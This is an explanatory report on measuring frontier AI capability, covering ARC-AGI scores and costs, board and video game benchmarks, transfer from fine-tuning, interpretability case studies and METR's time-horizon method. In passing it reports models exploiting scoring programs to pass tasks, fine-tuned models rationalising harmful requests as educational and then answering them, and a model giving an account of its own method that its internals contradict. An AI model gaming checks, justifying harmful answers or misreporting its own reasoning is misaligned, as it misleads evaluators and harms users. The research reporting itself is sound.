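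### Scores and costs on the ARC-AGI tests

Late-2026 models score close to the maximum on all three versions. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the figures for standard settings in *ARC Prize 2026*, some of which come from Faisal (2026). Each OpenAI row gives the best result from that generation of models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard settings (%) | ARC-AGI-3, provider's settings (%) |
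|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5 | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

The average person does worse than this on the grid puzzles, scoring about 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Still, at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task within two attempts. The human standard for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public, and people have solved every game.

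Prices also fell quickly. In June 2025, Claude Opus 4 had the best ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's comparison, 8.6% at $1.93 a task. In the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at $1.68 a task on its low setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On its highest setting, it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.33 a task.

ARC-AGI-3 costs far more because a model has to respond after every move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the full test cost $26,098 when the model scored 62.7% and $18,817 when it scored 99.9%. Turning reasoning off under the standard settings raised the cost to $49,791 and lowered the score to 35.2%. People earned $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

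The two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because the settings change what the model can carry forward. Under the standard settings, it keeps only the notes it writes. Under the provider's settings, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations instead of losing them. The dispute over these settings began in July 2026, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to discarded reasoning. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

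The score under the provider's settings is useful for judging whether GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, and the standard score is useful for judging how well it decides what to write down. Under the provider's settings, it scored at least 96.7% even with reasoning off. Settings alone don't explain the recent progress, since OpenAI's best standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

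Astra also learned the games with little experience. On its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It took notes on the game's objects and controls in its own shorthand. In a separate set-up that allowed programming, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, added combat rules after it met the guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. These results are evidence that models can infer new rules from a few observations.

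The remaining objection is that practice can give a model priors about which kinds of rule to try, even though it can't supply the rule of a hidden task. Developers can have a model practise on thousands of puzzles they make in the same style, or on the public tasks themselves. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the training of o3-preview, an early version of its o3 model, had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that this version scored 75.7% on tasks held back from the public, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

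Results from the public competition partly support this objection. Entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.0% in 2025 to 91.3% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard. Such a small model can hardly have broad intelligence, so specialised preparation must raise scores on these puzzles considerably.

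A system can also be prepared to learn during the test itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available language model. The entry scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, with no training on the test games. A person designed that routine, so the designer deserves part of the credit for the efficient learning.

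ARC Prize calls Astra's result progress towards generalisation but doesn't regard the model as AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most work outside a test. The high scores are strong evidence that frontier models can learn new rules in small, closed worlds, but much weaker evidence that they can do so where goals are vague and mistakes take months to show.

### Games with and without written strategy

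Full-length games require a player to apply the rules well for hours, and they vary widely in how much published advice exists about them. Slay the Spire, a video game in which players build a deck of cards as they climb a tower, came out nearly a decade ago, so a model could have read a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models could barely beat the game at first, but six months later they won more than nine runs in ten on the basic setting. GPT-6 Astra's win rate on that setting was 98%.

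At the hardest difficulty, Astra won only 17% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. To check how much prior knowledge mattered, Epoch's researchers also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. That setting is easier, so the higher win rate is weak evidence on its own, but Astra also came closer to the top players' rate. This would be odd if Astra had relied mainly on the years of published advice about the original game.

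The sequel is fairly similar to the original, though. Strong players quoted by the newsletter Bayjinger say that experience with the first game carries over quite directly. A model that succeeds at the sequel therefore doesn't need advice about that exact game, but it could still be using advice about the original.

Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, is a better test of learning from scratch. Epoch AI chose it for a benchmark because models were unlikely to have memorised it. Models receive the rules, a card database and a map, play the opening part of the game ten times, and take notes between attempts. Only the last two attempts count, and the score is the number of objectives reached out of 21. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the internet largely lacks useful advice on playing this version well.

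Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no improvement from repeated play. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and random play took 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck could score twice as much as the worst. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble applying good advice as well as discovering it. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

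Newer models did learn. Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten attempts with its score in a separate run of only two, which separates the benefit of practice from initial skill. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have outscored the median human player on average and have occasionally matched the best.

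Part of Astra's jump came from a single card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without realising its full potential, and the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but discovering the trick without a guide is some evidence of deep competence. The human comparison group was fairly small: 13 people from the benchmark designers' own networks, who could spend up to 60 hours on the game.

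### Whether training in one subject improves others

All these tests measure what a finished model can do. Researchers can also study transfer by training a model on one subject and measuring how its scores on other subjects change. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on about 20,000 maths problems with long chains of thought and correct answers.

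The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent after different kinds of training. Countdown is a simple game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training material | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Maths, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
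| Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Ren and colleagues think the 19-point gain in science came from procedures the model learned, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Maths problems contain no graduate biology, so the gain must come from something other than new facts. Learning to present answers properly was not the main cause either, because the version without the reasoning gained only about 4 points. The Countdown results also support their explanation, since the game teaches almost nothing except how to search.

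Training on programming also improved maths. In a separate run, the model trained on programming problems and reached 60.3% in competition maths. Its gain was 89% as large as the gain from training on maths itself. Training on maths produced 60% as large a gain in programming as training on programming did. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how closely related the subjects are.

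The same maths material helped weaker models much less. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 36 points in competition maths but only 2 in programming, where the 14B model gained 18. The study tested models as small as 1.7 billion parameters, and the weaker ones gained little or got worse, even in maths. They wrote longer answers, apparently imitating the style of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. Whether training produces a general skill therefore depends on what the model can already do.

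Whether a skill appears to transfer also depends on when training stops. After one pass through the maths material, the 14B model was much better at maths but had gained little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved on all of these. Some earlier reports that fine-tuning doesn't transfer may have come from stopping too soon. Unwanted habits transferred as well. The trained models more often produced reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for example by calling them educational, and then answered them.

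These gains may be larger than a frontier model would get from further training. The 14B model had not yet learned to reason at length, and the maths training may have helped it use knowledge it already had. A frontier model already reasons at length, so more maths training can't teach it to do so.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is less complete. Ren and colleagues describe a common view, based on 2025 studies of synthetic tasks and maths, that reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning memorises. Their results weaken the claim about fine-tuning but don't test the one about reinforcement learning. When Epoch tried models on its own work, the leading models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and worse at designing experiments and interpreting results, which is consistent with limited transfer. But designing experiments and interpreting results may be harder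 tasks, and developers change many parts of training at once, so the gap is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning.

A controlled test would train two copies of the same capable model. One copy would get reinforcement learning in maths and programming, and the other would get the same amount of training on unrelated material, to control for the effect of extra training. Experts would then grade both copies' answers on tasks such as planning an experiment, without knowing which copy had produced which answer. Academic researchers could do this with an open model, but only the developer of a frontier model has the access needed to train it this way.

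## Looking inside a model for lookup, shortcuts or general procedures

Two systems can agree on every question in a test and still differ on questions outside it. A table that lists the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 gives the same million answers as a program that adds digit by digit, but only the program can add 1,000 and 1. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

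Longer or stranger tests can expose such a system, but an evaluator has to guess where to look. Examining a model's internals can suggest where it will fail.

### Probing, intervening and tracing

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To probe a model, researchers record its activations for many inputs and fit a simple formula that uses the activations to predict some fact, such as a taxi's current location. If the formula works on new inputs, the activations contain that fact, but the model may not use it.

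Researchers use interventions to test whether a model uses the information found inside it. They can switch off part of the network, replace its activations with those from a different prompt, or push the activations in a chosen direction, and see whether the answer changes. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Pushing a model's activations along it makes the model fixate on the bridge.

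A circuit is a set of parts in a model that together carry out a procedure. To trace one, researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with only a few units active at a time, and calculate how much each active unit contributes to later ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, and the trace ran at least partly through units for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model instead proposed asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model made an intermediate diagnosis, but it covers only one prompt, and the substitute only approximates the original model.

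### A small network that learns an exact rule

Arithmetic is a good test case because the correct procedure is known. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as a clock does at 12, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

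The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines the angles for $a$ and $b$ using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With only the lowest frequency, $k=1$, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network used five higher frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

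Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by showing that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They found that the rotation circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as a training penalty on large weights removed those answers. Testing accuracy on new pairs before the jump would therefore have missed the general procedure that was already forming.

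A network that uses this mechanism should make almost no errors on any of the 12,769 pairs, including those left out of training. It should have no ability outside them, because it cannot represent an input such as 114. The network is competent within this small family of problems, but it hasn't learned addition in general.

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. Researchers can also miss a clean procedure by using the wrong analysis. Networks that learned multiplication with a wrap-around seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applied a transform suited to multiplication. This showed that the networks convert multiplication into addition,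 as logarithms do. For example, if numbers wrap round at 7, then 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$. To multiply 6 by 4, add the exponents to get $3^7$, which is 3, the correct product.

### How language models add

General-purpose language models seem to use a less tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, as they answered short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced each part's activations with those from another problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough for most of the model's performance on these problems.

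Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to even numbers or to a particular range of inputs. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of suitable answers, and their combined effect usually made the right answer the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the heuristics built up gradually, and no exact algorithm replaced them.

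When Llama3-8B made a mistake, it still had the relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. This predicts errors scattered among ordinary numbers, with no clear boundary between success and failure. It doesn't predict success on much longer numbers, because Llama3-8B reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens and splits longer ones into several.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude does addition and found a more orderly combination, as Queloz and Beckmann recount. For 36 + 59, one path produced an estimate near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. If the last digit is right, the possible answers are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it is further off, the answer should usually be wrong by exactly ten. An evaluator can check for this pattern of errors without access to the model's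 internals.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. That method works, but the trace showed that Claude had used a different one. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it did the work.

Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) later located 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that handle both ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February. This reuse is much better evidence of a general procedure than success on ordinary sums alone. The neurons represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. But 100 is a multiple of all these periods, so the circles can't distinguish 14 from 114. The model has to get the hundreds from somewhere else, and a failure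 there should produce errors that are multiples of 100.

The finding also makes the contrast between heuristics and algorithms less sharp. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a crude heuristic when examined alone, but its response could equally come from a circular representation with a period of 2.

### A taxi model that fails at detours

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether transformers form one by training them on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

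On ordinary trips, nearly all the turns were legal, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of its moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They also compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The table shows the score on this comparison, where 1 is perfect, and the percentage of valid routes at different detour rates.

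| Training routes | Same-place score | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa describes the 1% test as closing streets, but the published experiment created detours by forcing turns and left every street open.

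The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-wandering model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone didn't explain the result. Vafa, Chen and colleagues concluded that all the models were far from recovering the street map.

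That conclusion was wrong for the random-wandering model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of intersections from the model's activations at least nine times out of ten. They also edited the activations to move the taxi's apparent position to another intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials, so it was using the map.

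The model had trouble keeping track of its location. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and a wrong intersection can become more active. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at its real location. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of successful trips in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

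In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections to the same standard. All three models failed at least some detours, but only one had a good map. The difference matters to developers because a model that loses track of its position needs a different remedy from one that never learned the streets.

Training data probably explains much of this contrast. A model trained on random routes sees combinations of streets that efficient trips never use. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

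### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also learn a real regularity other than the one researchers had in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force to test whether it would generalize from them according to Newton's law, $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$.

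The model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A program searched for the formula that best fitted them and found a different wrong law in each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance has no effect. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible with the right information.

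The study also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten force values and had them fill in the remaining values, mostly with poor results. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Like the students who missed the tumour analogy, the models may not have recognised which knowledge applied.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the small transformer's failure. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It formed only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out forces. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network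 could see.

With 100 past positions, the network encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

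where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the current position and $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The network can read the first two terms from its input, so what it has left to learn is the acceleration.

The researchers therefore supplied an important part of the physics when they cut the input to two positions. Their probes showed that the force was present in the activations, but not that the network used it. The network with 100 positions had still learned something like Kepler's rule that planets move in ellipses, rather than merely memorising orbits, and it predicted more accurately than the two-position network. An ellipse rule should fail if a second large planet pulls the orbit out of shape, whereas a force rule could be extended to that case, but neither study tested this.

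### When a collection of heuristics is enough

Finding a heuristic inside a model doesn't show whether the model is competent. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the assumption that an answer can't reflect understanding if a simple heuristic helped produce it. Claude's estimate of "near 92" is not enough to give the answer on its own, but combined with the last digit it determines the answer.

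I think this reply succeeds when the heuristics cover the whole family of problems in the claim. For two-digit addition, that depends on whether the estimate is always close enough. Llama3-8B's heuristics don't amount to an exact rule even for small numbers, because the model makes errors on them. In the 2025 study's Othello tests, models often reconstructed the board incorrectly but with the same set of legal moves, which is enough for playing legal moves but not for reporting every piece. Even so, pretraining on Othello games raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%, so the models had learned a good deal about the board that their original task didn't directly require.

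Some heuristics do undermine a claim of competence. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews reliably but relied on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews. Swapping the names often reversed the classification. They also describe a model in which one circuit correctly identified the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model overrode it when the premises sounded implausible. An evaluator who finds a sound circuit therefore has to check that it controls the answer. If it doesn't, the model may still be competent, since researchers have found several largely separate circuits in GPT-2 that can each do the same task.

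### How far this applies to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than today's frontier models, as Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old. We know from the small models that training on prediction can produce exact rules, loose collections of heuristics, and accurate maps that a model uses unreliably, but not how common each of these is in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A larger model can store more answers, but it also trains on more varied data, which seems to have helped the taxi and Othello models.

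Reasoning in text makes the comparison even harder. The addition studies examined answers that a model gave without writing out steps. A frontier model can split a long sum into single digits and write down each carry, so heuristics that are reliable for small sums could let it add very long numbers correctly. Tracing one step would show how the model adds two digits, but not how it chose the method or whether it would notice a mistake many steps later.

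Outsiders can't examine the activations of most frontier models, but they can test predictions that come from smaller ones. If a frontier model's wrong answers in quick addition are mostly off by exactly ten, it may be combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit, as Claude did. If it gives valid directions until someone forces a wrong turn, testers can ask for its current location and then supply the correct one in the prompt. A model that has lost track of its location should then give better directions.

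## Measuring performance on long tasks

When a programmer fixes one fault in a complex system, another often appears, and it may make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Long tasks like this test coherence, the criterion for depth that short questions can't test. The solver has to keep using earlier findings, change the plan when an assumption fails, and catch mistakes before later work depends on them. A solver can recall many of the individual steps but is less likely to recall the whole sequence, because each step depends on what the solver has just found.

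METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the word "task" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* only for a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems would take one person a thousand hours, but a thousand people could finish them in an hour, so METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

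### How errors compound

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. If it gets each step right with probability $q$, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it completes $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The same improvement raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

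A model can therefore complete tasks ten times as long, without learning a new method, by making a tenth as many errors per step. It would gain about as much if it still made errors on 1% of steps but noticed and corrected nine out of ten of them. A score on long tasks doesn't show which of these changes produced the gain, even though noticing and correcting errors is one of the criteria for depth and making fewer errors may only reflect more careful execution.

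Real projects don't divide into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured length by the time a person needs, and suggested that a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of that time. The chance of success then halves with every additional period $h$, as a radioactive sample does:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

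Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = h \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32h$. If Ord's assumption holds, a model should succeed half the time on tasks about 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It is the human completion time of tasks that a model finishes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The calculation has four steps:

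1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased their number from 170 to 228. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), it uses an expert's value because it has no valid human times.
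3. The model attempts each task about six times, with access to tools. Reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

If $t$ is the human time for a task, the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t = h$ this equals one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

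$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}.$$

METR chose this curve for convenience and doesn't derive it from a theory of how models fail. The choice may not matter much for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both METR's curve and a constant failure rate to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two methods agreed closely on the ranking and gave similar horizons.

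A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR expects that someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026. Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026) gives it as 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so the 50% horizon was about 10 times as long, and $\beta$ was about 0.6. At a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 3 hours 52 minutes.

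The gap could mean that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because a model that gets through the first hour has found a sound approach. But the same curve can also arise if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose tasks of every length come in three equally common kinds. The model's chance of success halves with every hour of human time on the first kind and every 12 hours on the second, while on the third the model never fails. The table compares this imaginary mixture with a single constant failure rate and with METR's curve, all in per cent.

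| Human time for the task | METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | One constant failure rate | Three kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| 1 hour | 81 | 94 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 66 | 79 | 62 |
| 12 hours | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 24 hours | 40 | 25 | 42 |

The mixture has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 67 minutes, almost the same as Claude's, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. As tasks get longer, the model fails nearly all of the hardest kind, while its successes on the easiest kind keep its average success rate up.

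METR's data on GPT-5 resemble the 12-hour row of this example. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore combines tasks the model can do reliably with tasks of similar length that it can't do at all.

Ord noted in 2025 that this kind of averaging could make the failure rate appear to fall. In February 2026, after other researchers had fitted more flexible curves, he nevertheless concluded that the rate probably does fall during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't establish this. If the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, the data are compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task. If it is exactly four times, the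 data rule out only a falling rate.

The unevenness also makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. In the example, it is 67 minutes across all tasks but 3 hours 52 minutes for the middle kind of task. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. His statistical model separates the average success rate over all tasks of a given length from the success rate on a task of typical difficulty.

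Occasional failures on easy tasks also contribute to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR recalculated Claude's horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which reduced the ratio between them from about 10 to less than 4.5. The 50% horizon fell even though the modified results were strictly better, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and became steeper without the failures on short tasks.

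The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measure of reliability. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons (2026) calls it "kind of an afterthought" and explains that better results on very hard tasks can lower it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that METR originally reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which gives a ratio of 5.5. Zhao's fit to METR's older data implies a ratio of about 3.5 for the same model. At the time, METR's calculation included a curve-flattening penalty, which METR removed in March 2026.

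### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task help evaluators separate luck from differences between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, about 60% of METR's sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so even among tasks of similar length, a model's success depends heavily on which task it gets.

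Repeated runs can also test whether the failure rate within a task is constant. If it is, a model is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a comparable two-hour task, because both cases involve two hours in which it could fail. This remains true after averaging over tasks with different failure rates. By the same reasoning, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs should be a quarter of the single-run 50% horizon.

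Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. One explanation is that the failure rate rises during a task, perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones. Another is that a task twice as long for a person is often more than twice as hard for a model.

Zhao's own results point the same way for the five frontier models in METR's older data but are less consistent for the ten in the newer data. When Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none of those ten gave a clear result. The method also assumes that a task's difficulty relative to its length doesn't vary systematically with length. METR's data can't be used to test the underlying question directly, since they never include the same task at several lengths.

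The strong agreement between runs may partly reflect recall. If a model always solves one two-hour task and never solves another, it may lack a skill the second task requires, or it may have seen something similar to the first. An evaluator could test for recall by altering the tasks the model always solves while keeping the time they take humans about the same. If the model then fails, recall is a plausible explanation for its earlier success. Shorter versions of the tasks it never solves would show whether it lacks a necessary skill or loses track over time.

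### Errors in the horizons

The human times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% is plausible. It would raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

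METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would have needed more time than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, late November 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

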